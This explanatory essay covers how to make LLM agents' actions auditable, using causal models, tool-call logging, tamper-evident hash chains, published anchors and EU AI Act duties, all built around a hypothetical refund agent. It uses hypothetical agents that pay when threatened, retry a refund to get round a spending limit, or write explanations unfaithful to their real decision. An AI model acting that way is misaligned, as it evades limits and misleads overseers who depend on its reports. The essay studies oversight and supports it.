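# Agent architectures in which every action has an auditable causal trace

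## What makes a record of an action a causal account?

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses actions that change something outside it. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, which reads a description of the situation and writes the next step. That step may be a call to a tool such as a database, a mail server or a payment system. Because these agents move money, delete files and write to customers, the people responsible for them need to find out why a given action happened. An action is traceable when a record shows what produced it, and auditable when someone else can check that record.

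To make an agent's actions traceable, some engineers log every tool call, split the agent into modules, write its decision procedure as a program, or train a decision tree to copy a network's choices. Others keep the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts, or record the computation inside the network. Each method produces a record, but the record may show what caused the action or only an explanation that somebody, possibly the agent, composed later. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They argue that in most deployed systems nobody could establish with confidence what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible.

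### One refund, three records

As a smaller example, a shop runs an agent that handles complaints. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, gives the order number and threatens a bad review. The agent reads the message, looks up the order (80 dollars, 12 days old), checks the shop's refund rule (full price within 30 days) and refunds the 80 dollars.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which uses a similar refund agent, defines the agent's state at each step as the standing instructions, tool descriptions and full message history from which it decides what to do. The policy maps that state to the next action. Here the policy is a language model, which samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same state can lead to different actions. The trace is the record of the run that an auditor must use to explain the payment.

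Suppose three such records survive. The first is a list of calls: read ticket, look up order, fetch rule, issue refund of 80. The second is the agent's own explanation, that it refunded the order because the lamp broke and the order was within the 30-day window. The third is a line from a rule engine showing that the rule "if the order is at most 30 days old, refund the price" fired when the order was 12 days old.

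The list does not show whether the agent would have paid if the order had been 45 days old. The lookup comes before the refund, but that would be true whether the payment depended on the order's age, on its price alone, or on nothing in the order. The explanation implies that the agent would not have paid. This may be wrong, because the agent might have written the same sentence if the threat of a bad review had led it to pay. The rule line also implies that the agent would not have paid, and this is right if the payment system pays whatever the rule engine outputs. If the language model chose the payment and another component then looked for a rule that fitted, the rule line is no better evidence than the explanation.

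In the philosophy of science, James Woodward's interventionist theory holds that an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about its outcome (*Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). True statements can fail to do this. In the standard example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant, but the pills do not explain the outcome because he would not have become pregnant without them. A refund log contains many facts that are similarly irrelevant to the payment, such as the customer's postcode and the hour of the call. A causal account of the payment names factors that, if changed, would have changed the payment in the way the account describes. A post-hoc account comes from outside the process that chose the action, and may or may not match that process.

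### The refund as a causal model

A structural causal model makes the what-if questions exact. It consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that the equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so the right side determines the left and not the reverse. Four variables are enough to model the refund: T is the ticket, O is the order, R is the amount the rule allows, and A is the amount the agent pays.

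```
T -----> O -----> R -----> A
|                          ^
+ - - - - - - - - - - - - -+

O = the order whose number appears in T
R = the price of O if O is at most 30 days old, otherwise 0
A = R
```

The dashed line is a route that may or may not exist; leave it out for the moment. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run. It replaces that variable's equation and leaves the rest alone, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) pictures as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. In the usual notation, the agent never pays when the rule allows nothing:

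P(A = 80 | do(R = 0)) = 0

Setting R to 0 leaves the order's age unchanged, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. A counterfactual applies the same operation to one past run, for example to work out what the agent would have paid had R been 0, with the same ticket, the same order and all else as it was. When the policy is a language model, the answer is usually a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability.

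R is a mediator, an intermediate element through which a cause has its effect. Without the dashed line it is a complete mediator, because the ticket and the order can affect the payment only through R. Now suppose that the language model reads the ticket again when it sets the amount, and that its last equation is A = 80 if T contains a threat, and A = R otherwise. The dashed line then exists. It is a side path, a route by which an input affects the action without passing through the recorded element. On the day in question, the rule allowed 80, the ticket contained a threat, and the agent paid 80, so all three records are the same with or without the side path. The two versions differ only under do(R = 0), when the agent without the side path pays nothing and the agent with it pays 80.

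*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes the same structure in court cases about hiring. An applicant's sex may affect the decision through qualifications without making the employer liable. The employer has to show that sex has no direct influence, meaning that the decision would have been the same for an applicant of the other sex with everything else unchanged. The corresponding check on the refund agent is to hold R fixed and change the ticket.

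The result of the test can depend on the value at which R is held. With R at 80, the agent pays 80 with or without the threat, but with R at 0, it pays 80 if threatened and nothing otherwise. An auditor who tested only at R's actual value would pass an agent that pays anyone who threatens it. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The treatment seems to have no direct effect when aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but the effect appears at any other level.

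In the run of the agent with the side path, the refund would still have been paid if the threat had been absent, because the rule would have triggered it, or if R had been 0, because the threat would have. A simple "but for" test would therefore conclude that neither caused the refund. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case, in which fire A burns down a house before fire B arrives. Juries call A the cause, although B would have destroyed the house anyway. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the effect must depend on the candidate cause under some contingency, such as fire B never having started, and the contingency must not disturb the process that actually produced the effect. If the agent checks for threats first and never reads R, the threat is the cause. To show this, the diagram above would need another variable for whether the agent read R.

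Halpern and Pearl accept that causes are relative to the model someone chooses, and think this rightly makes the debate about whether the model fits the world. An audit therefore needs evidence for the causal diagram itself. An auditor can largely read the diagram's arrows off the code of an ordinary program, but for a neural network someone has to establish them by intervening on the network.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

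Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, since people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model.

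Explanations that an agent writes after acting are especially exposed to this confusion. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, model the situation with two equations:

Y = f(X, U₁)
Z = g(X, Y, U₂)

In the causal model, X is the prompt, Y is the decision, Z is the explanation, and the U terms are hidden influences. The explanation depends on the decision but not the reverse, so changing Z would not change Y. Z can still be accurate. The test is to add one factor to the prompt and see how the decision and explanation change. In the paper's example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and attributes this to helpfulness. Suppose adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to "to take credit". A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy. The paper's term for an explanation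 that still cites generosity is a "paper trail". An explanation should mention the added factor if and only if that factor changed the decision, so an explanation that lists everything also fails.

Fidelity is the percentage of cases in which a substitute model chooses the same action as the original. A high percentage is reassuring, so fidelity is easy to mistake for faithfulness. It matters for surrogates, which are simpler models used to explain the original while the original keeps acting. Suppose the shop fits a small decision tree to last year's tickets and gets the rule "pay if the order is at most 30 days old". If 2 tickets in 100 combined a threat with an older order, the tree agrees with the threat-sensitive agent 98 per cent of the time, but it misses the cases an auditor is looking for. High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions also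 reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, and they left open whether it is sound. The refund agent is a reason to doubt it, since the tree matches nearly all of the agent's decisions without considering threats.

A faithful record does not have to be correct. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) reserves the term "validity" for whether the steps themselves are sound. If the agent misread a 45-day-old order as 12 days old and paid for that reason, a trace that records "12 days" is faithful but invalid, and the shop needs that trace to find the fault.

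Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as a problem that is still open, because researchers can measure it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may give conflicting results.

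### How fine should the record be?

A record would be causally complete if it saved every weight of the agent's neural network, every activation (the numbers the network computes between input and output) and every random draw. Anyone with that record could rerun a decision, change any number and see how the agent's action changes, but nobody could audit the decision just by reading the record. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) wrote that researchers with all the weights and elementary operations of a Go-playing network still could not say how it chooses one move over another. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible courses of play. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspected that for complicated tasks there may be none that works.

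A one-line reason for an action is easy to read but may be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a technique in which one component describes a network's internal state in words and another rebuilds the state from that description. The description may be plausible, for instance that the model is deciding to soften bad news, and still be unfaithful to the state. The words may also become a private code that lets the second component rebuild the state perfectly but that people can't understand.

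Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver holds that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse was only a sketch of a mechanism, because it did not specify the molecules that open and close channels in the cell membrane. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens's example of a broken window supports the critics' view, at least for audits. Most of the physical details affect how the glass shatters but not whether it does. Similarly, a shop usually wants to know why the agent paid 80 dollars rather than nothing, and much of the network's arithmetic could have been different without changing that.

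A coarse record needs a guarantee that its omissions are harmless. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the condition. A coarse model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system if, for every permitted intervention, intervening on the detailed system and translating the result into coarse terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. The paper's example is a network of thirteen units that implements a seven-variable circuit. The circuit checks whether inputs one and two match, whether inputs three and four match, and whether those two answers agree. "One and two match" corresponds to a pair of hidden units having equal values, and a whole layer of four units has no counterpart in the circuit. Despite these differences, the circuit's answers about what would happen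 under an intervention also hold for the network.

That counts against *RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning models. *RFEval* holds that a truly faithful account would require interpreting things like all of a model's activation values, so it tests behaviour instead. If Geiger and colleagues are right, "the rule allows 80" could stand for thousands of numbers inside the refund agent and still be a true causal account. But someone would have to show that overwriting those numbers changes the payment as the diagram predicts.

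### Three demands on a record

An auditable causal trace, then, has to meet three demands, each of which a record can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. The record lies on the path to the action.
2. The record predicts what interventions do.
3. An outsider can check it.

A recorded element lies on the causal path to an action if changing the element changes the action and no other path bypasses it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement for a self-driving system that writes its reasoning before it steers. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right" in the reasoning, the planned course must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the old course through another channel. Agreement between reasoning and steering is necessary but not sufficient, because a system can write a consistent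 trace and compute its course by another route.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful, relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, if it predicts the interventions' observed effects within that tolerance. Naming the family matters because causal regularities hold only within limits. Hooke's law, for example, gives a spring's force only until the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, an account of the refund agent that holds for order ages from 1 to 60 days may fail for a ticket in another language.

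An outsider can check only what the system records and lets them see. Nian and colleagues define auditability as a property of the system, which must produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for someone to determine compliance and assign responsibility. They require evidence only of actions that a rule might govern, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, not of every internal state. A missing field can make compliance impossible to determine. For example, if refunds above 50 dollars need a manager's approval and the log doesn't record approvals, the other entries can't show whether an 80-dollar refund was allowed.

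A record can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The full dump of the network lies on the causal path and supports any prediction, but it is unreadable. The decision tree with 98 per cent fidelity is easy to check but played no part in the payment. A rule engine wired directly to the payment system meets all three requirements well for the step from order to payment, but its record doesn't show how the language model picked that order number out of the customer's message.

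## What does a log of tool calls show?

A log of tool calls is one of the easiest records to keep of what an agent does. The model only outputs a request, such as "refund order 80412". An ordinary program around the model carries out each request and can log it at the same time.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, is drafting a common format for these logs. The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. Spans can contain other spans. In an example from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, one span covers the agent's whole run and contains a span for each model call and each tool call. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the outer span records the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier, and the names of the model requested and the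 model that answered. The tool spans follow *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and record the tool's name, a call identifier and the type of any error.

In this format the refund agent's log would look roughly like this (the identifiers and times are invented):

```
invoke_agent   refund-agent, version 3, conversation 7741   10:02:11-10:02:20
|
+- chat           model M                                   10:02:11
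+- execute_tool   read_ticket                               10:02:12
|                   * arguments: ticket 5519
|                   * result:    "The lamp arrived broken ..."
+- chat           model M                                   10:02:13
+- execute_tool   look_up_order                             10:02:14
|                   * arguments: order 80412
|                   * result:    order 80412, price 80, age 12 days
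+- chat           model M                                   10:02:15
+- execute_tool   fetch_refund_rule                         10:02:16
|                   * result:    full price within 30 days
+- chat           model M                                   10:02:17
+- execute_tool   issue_refund                              10:02:19
                    * arguments: order 80412, amount 80
                    * result:    paid
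```

The log includes the contents marked with asterisks only if the shop opts in. Prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, so under OpenTelemetry's conventions, logging software should not capture them by default. Capturing tool arguments and results is also optional. With the default settings, the log shows that a tool named "issue_refund" ran at 10:02:19, but not how much it refunded. A shop can choose to record the contents in the log, or store them elsewhere under tighter access controls and keep only a reference in the span.

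| Question | Does the default log settle it? | Does the log with contents settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent issue a refund, and when? | Yes | Yes |
| How much did it pay, and for which order? | No | Yes |
| What had the model read before it paid? | No | Yes |
| Did a manager approve the payment? | No | No |
| Would the agent have paid for a 45-day-old order? | No | No |
| Did the threat of a bad review affect the payment? | No | No |

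Even the "yes" answers depend on which parts of the system send records to the log. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that a gateway, a server through which a company routes its model traffic, misses any tool that the application runs locally. Wang, who writes for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, also reports that the format is unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and on 21 August it still marked them as in development and had made no official release. Field names may therefore change between versions of a shop's log.

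### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to what the log must contain. They write the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ): the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each part needs its own property of the system:

1. **Action recoverability.** The log shows what happened. The paper measures this as the share of relevant actions that appear at all, and as the share of necessary fields that survive for each one. The default refund log does well on the first measure and badly on the second, because it contains the refund but not the amount.
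2. **Lifecycle coverage.** The log shows retries, approvals and handoffs as well as the final action. Suppose the agent first tried to pay 120 dollars, a spending limit stopped it, and it tried again with 80. An auditor who sees only the second call can't tell an ordinary refund from an attempt to get round the limit.
3. **Policy checkability.** A machine could decide from the log whether the action broke a rule.
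4. **Responsibility attribution.** The log links the action to the whole chain behind it. If another agent sorted the tickets and told the refund agent to pay, a log that names only the refund agent breaks the chain.
5. **Evidence integrity.** Nobody could have altered the log unnoticed.

The paper treats all five properties as necessary because each can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues found that none of eleven earlier works on testing, monitoring and auditing AI systems covered all five. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected.

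They also argue that no sixth property is needed. Privacy, for instance, limits how a shop may collect evidence but is not part of auditability. In their view, interpretability mostly reduces to recording each action in enough detail. Such a record may be enough to decide whether an action complied with a rule, but not to explain why the agent acted, since the refund agents with and without the side path can leave the same record.

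### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Take again the rule that refunds above 50 dollars need a manager's prior approval. Checking a log against it can have three outcomes: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log can't settle the matter. Nian and colleagues state a condition for the third outcome. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to decide it, L the log, and S the logged steps that could supply those fields. If S is not empty and some field in F is missing from every step in S, then

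π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable". For the approval rule, F contains the refund's amount, the manager's decision, the times of both, and something that ties the decision to this refund and not to another. If the log's format has no place for the manager's decision, logging more events does not help. A million refund entries lack the same field that one entry lacks.

The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which dates from after the move to the new repository, has no field for approvals, so a shop that relied on it would have to add one. The default settings also omit the refund amount, so the auditor couldn't tell which refunds the rule covers.

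The proposition is slightly too strong if read literally. A 40-dollar refund complies with the rule whether or not anyone approved it, so the missing field makes only the larger refunds undecidable. Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. It is still useful in practice because a shop can compare its rules with its log format before the agent handles any tickets.

Even with the field added, a missing entry can be ambiguous. If a refund has no approval entry, nobody may have approved it, or a manager may have approved it and the software failed to record it. The paper suggests explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leaves the problem open. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes the same ambiguity on monitoring dashboards, where an empty chart can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

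The extra logging need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against the rules before it runs. It records allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states, so an auditor can determine from the log whether the approval rule was followed. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a typical model call takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

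The framework covers only structural policies, its term for rules that a machine can check against recorded events. It does not cover a rule such as "threats must not influence refunds", because an auditor would need to know how much the threat influenced the model, and no event in the run supplies that value for the software to log.

### Order is not dependence

The refund log shows that the agent fetched the rule and then paid, but not that it paid because of the rule. In an example from *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026), a booking agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes before the confirmation, the run fails even though every step ran in the right order. The confirmation relied on an old price, and the log doesn't record what each step relied on.

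GRADE is a way of drawing an agent's run as a graph with two sets of arrows. Execution arrows show which agent acted and which step followed which, and software can read them straight off the log. Dependency arrows show which earlier steps a step relied on. Each dependency arrow carries a grade for how it is known:

- **Observed:** the trace shows the access, for example when a step edits a file that an earlier step also touched.
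- **Declared:** added logging records reads and writes that the raw trace omits.
- **Inferred:** an assumption supplies the arrow. The weakest assumption is "full history", that every step used every earlier step.

One of Zhao's methods links each step to the latest earlier step that produced an identifier it uses. On the refund log, this links the order lookup to the ticket, which contained the order number, and the refund to the lookup, which repeated it. Nothing links the refund to the rule, because the call contains only an order number and the figure 80, and both would be there even if the model had ignored the rule. The auditor probably cares most about this missing link. The shop could declare it by computing the amount in code and logging what that code read. Otherwise someone has to infer it.

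An observed arrow is also weaker than an arrow in a causal model. Zhao notes that it records shared access to a resource and does not prove reliance. The traces in tau-bench, one collection of runs, don't show which database reads a later write used, so Zhao links each consequential write to every earlier read. This method would link the refund to the order's age because the agent had looked it up, even if a different age would not have changed the payment.

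To see whether dependency arrows carry useful information, Zhao used them to predict which runs would fail, in six collections covering database tasks, software repair and web browsing. All the arrows in this test were observed ones. The baseline was run size: the number of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The score was the probability that the predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing. Adding four summaries of the arrows, such as the length of the longest chain, raised the score on three collections:

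| Collection | Run size alone | With observed arrows | With counterfeit arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (software repair) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| tau-bench (database tasks) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 |

The arrows did not improve prediction on the other three collections. The SWE-agent gain also disappeared when Zhao kept all runs of the same task together, so that the predictor was tested only on tasks it had not trained on.

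The last column comes from a preregistered test that compared the observed graphs with counterfeit ones, in which each step depends on the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. Zhao predicted that the observed arrows would do better than the counterfeit ones. After correction for multiple tests, they didn't on any of the six collections. The test had limited power, since two of the four summaries are the same for both graphs by construction, and it doesn't show that the arrows are useless. But it gives no reason to think that the gains came from knowing which step relied on which.

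Zhao's warning about run size matters for anyone who draws such graphs. Under the full-history assumption, a run of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 dependency arrows, so a run of 28 steps has 378, whatever the agent did. The graph therefore shows only the run's length. On SWE-Gym it still predicted failure better than the observed arrows did, with a score of 0.828. As with a surrogate's fidelity, good predictions here are no evidence that the explanation matches the process. Zhao recommends grading every arrow and comparing any result with both run size and counterfeit graphs.

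In a separate analysis, Zhao uses failed multi-agent runs from the Who&When benchmark, which labels the step at fault. Zhao ranks the steps by how likely each is to be at fault and compares the ranking with a guess based only on position. The ranking relies on eight execution features, such as how control passed between agents, so success at this task would not validate the dependency arrows.

### What caused the payment, and what caused the call

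With contents switched on, the log supports one causal claim well. The model can move the shop's money only through the "issue_refund" call, and the payment service behind that call is ordinary code. Let C be the amount that reaches the customer and A, as before, the amount the agent pays. Then C = A, and

P(C = 80 | do(A = 0)) = 0

provided that no clerk or second agent pays by another route. An auditor can conclude that this call sent the customer 80 dollars without knowing anything about the network that chose it. For many disputes, such as whether the shop paid twice or paid the wrong person, that is enough.

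The log provides less evidence of why the model made the call, but it can rule out some causes. A complete record of the messages sent to the model contains everything about this customer that could have influenced the choice. If no message mentioned the customer's earlier returns, those returns did not influence the payment. This inference is unreliable if the record is incomplete, and OpenTelemetry allows logging software to filter or truncate the messages.

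The log does not separate the effects of the remaining influences, such as the threat and the refund rule. OpenTelemetry has a field that counts how much text a model generated as reasoning but does not contain the text itself, and Wang notes that agent spans do not expose the model's private reasoning. To find out whether the threat or the rule led to the payment, someone would still have to change one of them and run the model again.

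## How can an outsider trust the log, and what does the law require?

The refund log is good evidence only if nobody has changed it since the agent ran. If it is an ordinary database table on the shop's servers, an administrator can edit any row. Suppose the agent mistakenly refunded 120 dollars for the 80-dollar lamp, and someone at the shop later changed the logged amount to 80. A customer, bank or regulator who receives the log needs a way to detect that change.

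Nian and colleagues grade log protection on a four-level scale. The last column below gives the main weakness of each level and is not part of their scale.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones | Whoever controls the storage can get round the refusal |
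| 2 | Hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before | Someone can rewrite the chain from the altered entry onwards |
| 3 | Digital signatures on entries or batches | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false log |

### Altering the middle of a three-entry chain

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same record always gives the same fingerprint. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format for agents, writes the link between entries as

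prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1)))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record so that the same content always produces the same bytes.

SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, but a toy function shows the principle. Each entry has one number. To compute an entry's fingerprint, the function multiplies the previous entry's stored fingerprint by 3, adds the new entry's number and keeps the last two digits.

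| Entry | Number | Stored fingerprint of previous entry | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order (price) | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2. Issue refund (amount) | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| 3. Email customer (messages sent) | 1 | 60 | 81 |

The administrator now changes the refund in entry 2 from 120 to 80. The entry's fingerprint becomes 3 × 80 + 80 = 320, or 20 after dropping the first digit. Entry 3 still stores the old fingerprint, 60, so an auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

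To hide it, the administrator can change the stored value in entry 3 to 20. The fingerprint of entry 3 then becomes 61 instead of 81, and any later entries must be updated the same way. A computer can do this quickly, even for a long log. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who kept the old final fingerprint, 81, can tell that it is not the original.

Another flaw of the toy function is that changing the refund to 220 would go unnoticed, because entry 2 would still have the fingerprint 60. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints instead of 100, and nobody has published a way to find two records that share one.

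Signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An administrator who can reach the log but not the private key can no longer repair the chain after a change. But if the shop holds the key, it can rewrite the log and sign it again, so the top level of the scale gives customers less protection against the shop than it gives the shop against intruders.

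### Anchoring the log outside the shop

The remedy is to put the latest fingerprint somewhere the shop can't change it, before any dispute begins. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. The recorder writes a record of each action. It has fields for the proposed call, the rule checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the data and code used, and who delegated the task.
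2. It links the records in a hash chain.
3. After every 100 records, it hashes their fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint M remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. An auditor can confirm that one record belongs to the batch with about seven other fingerprints instead of all 100 records.
4. It combines M with the previous batch's result, R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}), and publishes the 32 bytes of R_t on a public blockchain.

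The shop keeps the contents of the records and can encrypt each record with a separate key. It can then let an auditor read three records without revealing the other thousand.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how many attempts the system detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With anchoring |
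|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap two records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Show different people different histories | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain alone did not reveal changes to the last record, because no later entry held its fingerprint. It also can't reveal that a shop keeps two complete logs, since each is internally consistent, but one of them won't match the published fingerprint.

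The overhead is small. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging, an increase of about 27. The paper's abstract gives the added delay as about 48 microseconds, but that is the total. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The projected cost of anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 was 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself and 2.30 dollars on a network built on top of it.

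The batch size also determines how long the shop has to rewrite recent entries before their fingerprint is public. At one event per second, reducing the batch from 100 events to ten shortens that time from 100 seconds to ten, but raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, without a blockchain. If both sides of a dispute can agree in advance on a timestamping service or a shared public register, that may be simpler and cheaper. A blockchain is useful when they have no such agreement, but the researchers did not test the alternatives.

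Aegis, the checking program from the previous section, also signs and chains its records. Its median delay of 8.3 milliseconds is far longer than the Flight Recorder's, but most of it probably comes from sending each call to a separate service, scanning it and applying the shop's rules, not from keeping the record. In the same tests, which its developers ran, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks they had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The Flight Recorder's figures also come from its own developers.

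### Events that nobody recorded

A chain protects entries only after the recorder has written them. It can't show that the recorder wrote an entry for every action, or that the entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal, so a missing entry is as ambiguous as in an ordinary log. Someone who takes over the agent's server can write false entries from then on, and the chain will preserve them.

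This applies to reasons too. If the agent writes that it paid because the lamp was broken, a hash proves that nobody has changed the sentence since, but not that the breakage led to the payment. The Flight Recorder omits the model's written reasoning, and Sharif's format stores at most a hash of it.

Several proposals try to narrow the gap by no longer relying on the agent alone to keep records. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that individuals submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, and that expire after six months. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which the user, the agent and each outside service keep separate records that share an identifier. The payment service records the request it received, not the agent's report of it, so comparing the two logs reveals a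 refund that the agent's log omits. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record, or if all the parties collude.

The draft also separates two kinds of assurance, and a record can have either without the other. Attestation is evidence of which software produced a record and how that software was configured at the time. A transparency log, which is an append-only public register, proves that the record existed when someone registered it.

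The order of events must be proved separately. A shop could break the rule that refunds above 50 dollars need prior approval by paying first, then writing an approval with an earlier time. Sharif's draft requires high-risk systems to record the authorisation before any payment and the outcome after it. But the recorder itself fills in the field that marks a record as "pre-execution", so a dishonest recorder can put that label on a record written after the payment.

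Bradley B (2026), in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization*, proposes a stronger method. The manager's approval generates an unpredictable code that works once and soon expires, and the payment service refuses to pay without it. The payment can't then have come first, whatever the clocks show. This also gives the approval a causal role that a log field does not. For an 80-dollar refund,

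P(A = 80 | do(no approval)) = 0

The same draft would have systems sign a record of every refusal as well as every permission, because a log of actions omits actions that a rule prevented.

None of these drafts is a standard. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed an IETF working group to define common record formats and ways to pass audit information between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

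If the log is lost, an auditor may be able to recover a little from the agents' output. Nian and colleagues describe a method called implicit execution tracing, which slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a key. An auditor with the keys can then look for each agent's pattern in the text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored only 22 to 24 per cent on attribution to agents, though other methods scored between 0 and 4.

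The method works only if the operator planted the patterns when the agents wrote the text. It could help establish whether the refund agent or a second agent wrote an email's promise of a refund, but it can't establish whether the refund followed the shop's rules.

### Logs and reasons in EU law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties to keep logs and to explain decisions for high-risk systems. Many systems count as high-risk because their use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. The list doesn't include refunding lamps, but it probably covers an agent that decides whether a customer may pay in instalments.

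| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, who develops the system | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer, who uses the system | Monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an affected person who asks |

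Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system. It does not prescribe hash chains, signatures or a particular format. It specifies minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification.

These logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Sharif's draft, revised on 19 August 2026, still gives the date as 2 August 2026. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, but that rule comes from Articles 19 and 26. The draft cites Article 12 for a duty to follow recognised standards as well, which the article does not contain.

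A shop could meet all the logging duties and still be unable to give the explanation that Article 86 requires. Suppose the instalment agent reads an application, fetches a credit score and refuses. The log lists the applicant's income, address, score and missed payments, because the agent read them all, but it does not show which were the main elements of the decision. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if an employee made the final decision on the basis of the system's output, but only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

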